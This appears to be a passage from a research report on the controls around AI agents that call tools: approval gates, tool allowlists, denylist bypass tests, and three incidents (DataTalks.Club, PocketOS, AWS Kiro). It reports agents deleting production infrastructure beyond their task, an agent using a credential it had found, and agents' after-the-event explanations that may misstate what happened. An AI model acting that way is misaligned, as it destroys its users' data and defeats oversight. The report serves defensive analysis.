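Majeed and colleagues studied applications that call MCP servers. They searched GitHub up to June 2026, kept repositories with at least ten stars, and used a language model to identify 1,723 such applications. A second model classified each application's controls from its source code. When the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct.

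They define an approval gate as a step that intercepts a tool call before it runs and prompts the user to approve or deny it. The source code must clearly show that the tool does not run until the user responds. Of the 1,714 applications they could classify, 638 (37.2%) had such a gate.

Other controls were more common. Logging was present in 90.8% of applications, and 77.2% let users choose in advance which servers or tools to enable. One application in five had neither an approval gate nor a list of enabled tools, so the model could run any tool on any connected server just by requesting it. NextChat, for example, logs the call and passes it straight on.

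The 62.8% does not measure how many agents work without approval. Nearly a third of the sample consists of developers' testing tools and software that manages or relays connections to servers, some of which may leave approval to another program. A small project with ten stars counts as much as a popular application, and commercial products without public code are missing. On the other hand, an application counts as having a gate even if its users can switch it off for a tool. The desktop application 5ire, for instance, lets users choose whether to allow a tool always, never or once.

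For an overnight clean-up, an approval gate would only pause the work until morning, so the list of enabled tools matters more. For an agent that only reports, the team could enable `get_node_status` and leave `remove_node` disabled.

The lack of gates also matters more as agents make more changes. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's study of 177,436 published MCP tools, in which tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

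A confirmation prompt is useful only if the action waits for the user's answer. Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the warning about it, a flaw that Rashidi confirmed and Anthropic has since fixed.

Some developers rely instead on a denylist, which blocks particular shell commands and lets the rest run. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, in which a language model proposed ways around each list and software tried them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. A team that gives its agent a shell therefore can't count on a denylist to stop it from running `kubectl delete`.

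### Does any survey measure freshness?

No survey found so far measures freshness metadata, such as times to live or times of observation. Most of the measurements also predate 28 July 2026, when MCP made a time to live compulsory for some results. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the SpellSmith study, in which most tools had no output schema that could have required a time of observation.

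In Sohail's figures, 103 of the 179 registry entries (58%) led to a timeout or an error, so more than half of the listings were probably out of date. The problem is in the lists of servers, not the data that servers return, but it would immediately affect an agent that chose its tools from a registry.

### Three production failures

#### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost the infrastructure of the course platform DataTalks.Club while his coding agent was setting up an unrelated website. He describes the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The agent was Claude Code, and it worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. Events ran as follows:

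1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he wanted to save about $5–10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
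3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. It began to do so through AWS's command-line program.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one.
5. The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. The command deletes everything in the state file, which now listed the production systems.

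The deletion removed the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automated snapshots, the network and the load balancers. AWS found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it about 24 hours later.

The agent acted as if the state file listed only the duplicates, but it had the wrong list for the task. A version check would not have caught this, because it only detects whether production has changed since the agent looked. Grigorev does not describe the credential, but it evidently allowed the agent to delete production resources. A separate AWS account for the new website, with its own credential, would have prevented the loss. Deletion protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database, would have saved the database but not the network around it.

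Human approval might have failed here. Grigorev read the agent's explanation, found it logical and let the command run. Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. An approval prompt would have helped only if it had listed the production database among the targets.

Fortune (2026) traced the failure to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev puts more weight on his own decision to let an agent plan, apply and destroy infrastructure. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up a nightly test that restores a backup. He notes that anyone with command-line access can switch off deletion protection, so an agent with the same credential could too.

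#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported on 25 April 2026 that an agent had deleted the company's production database the day before. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the database in nine seconds with a single call to the API of Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

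According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume contained the production data and the recent backups. The agent used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that this token allowed such deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

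The work should have affected only staging, a copy of the system for testing, so the agent apparently treated the volume as part of staging. This is the weakest part of the evidence because some of the details come from the agent's own explanation, and The Verge advises readers to treat them with caution. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what produced the call. Railway's logs would be better evidence of which token made the call and what it deleted.

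Crane blames the two vendors more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* summarises his complaints that Railway's API deleted a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and issued tokens that worked across environments. He is a customer who was harmed, but his argument about the token is sound, because a token restricted to staging would have made the call fail regardless of what the agent had concluded about the volume.

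The case also shows that a short list of tools doesn't restrict an agent to the credentials the team meant it to use if the agent can read files and send web requests. The team has to keep other credentials where the agent can't read them.

#### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an interruption to Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers what they spend. The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and that the service was down for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

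Amazon rejects this explanation. It attributes the interruption to user error and a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which the changes ran), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer enquiries about it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action.

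The two explanations can both be true, because an agent can choose a deletion that the task did not need and a misconfigured role can allow it. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped the deletion, whoever requested it. But this doesn't settle whether an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment, and the newspaper's account suggests that this choice was unusual. Neither account describes what information Kiro had about the environment, so the case gives no evidence about out-of-date data.

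### How often do such failures happen?

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody has counted the actions that caused none. Three failures would be alarming among a thousand deletions but negligible among a billion. Larger collections have the same problem. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which is enough to reveal common patterns but not to calculate a rate, since the total number of agent actions is unknown.

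Public reports also favour conspicuous failures. A founder who loses a database in nine seconds has reason to write about it, and newspapers have reason to repeat the story. When an agent removes a node five seconds after a job starts, the job's owner may see only a crash and rerun the job. None of the three accounts describes a change between a check and an action like the one on node-17, but this is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

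Experiments can measure how often agents do things they weren't asked to do, but only for the tasks tested. Rashidi describes a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases under realistic prompts. That figure can't be converted into a rate of deleted databases, because it depends on what the agents were asked to do and what they were able to damage.

The operations team can estimate an upper limit on its own loss rate. If it has made *n* removals without losing a job, and the removals are independent, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 600 removals, the limit is 0.5%. The team would need about 22,500 removals without a loss to confirm a rate as low as one in 7,500, the estimate for a tool that checks and deletes within 0.08 seconds. At five removals a night, this would take over twelve years.

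Refusals provide useful data much sooner. If `remove_idle_node` refuses a request because the node has changed, and the record it returns shows a running job, then without the check the agent would have killed that job. Counting these refusals can show the team within weeks how often its agent tries to act on an outdated reading.
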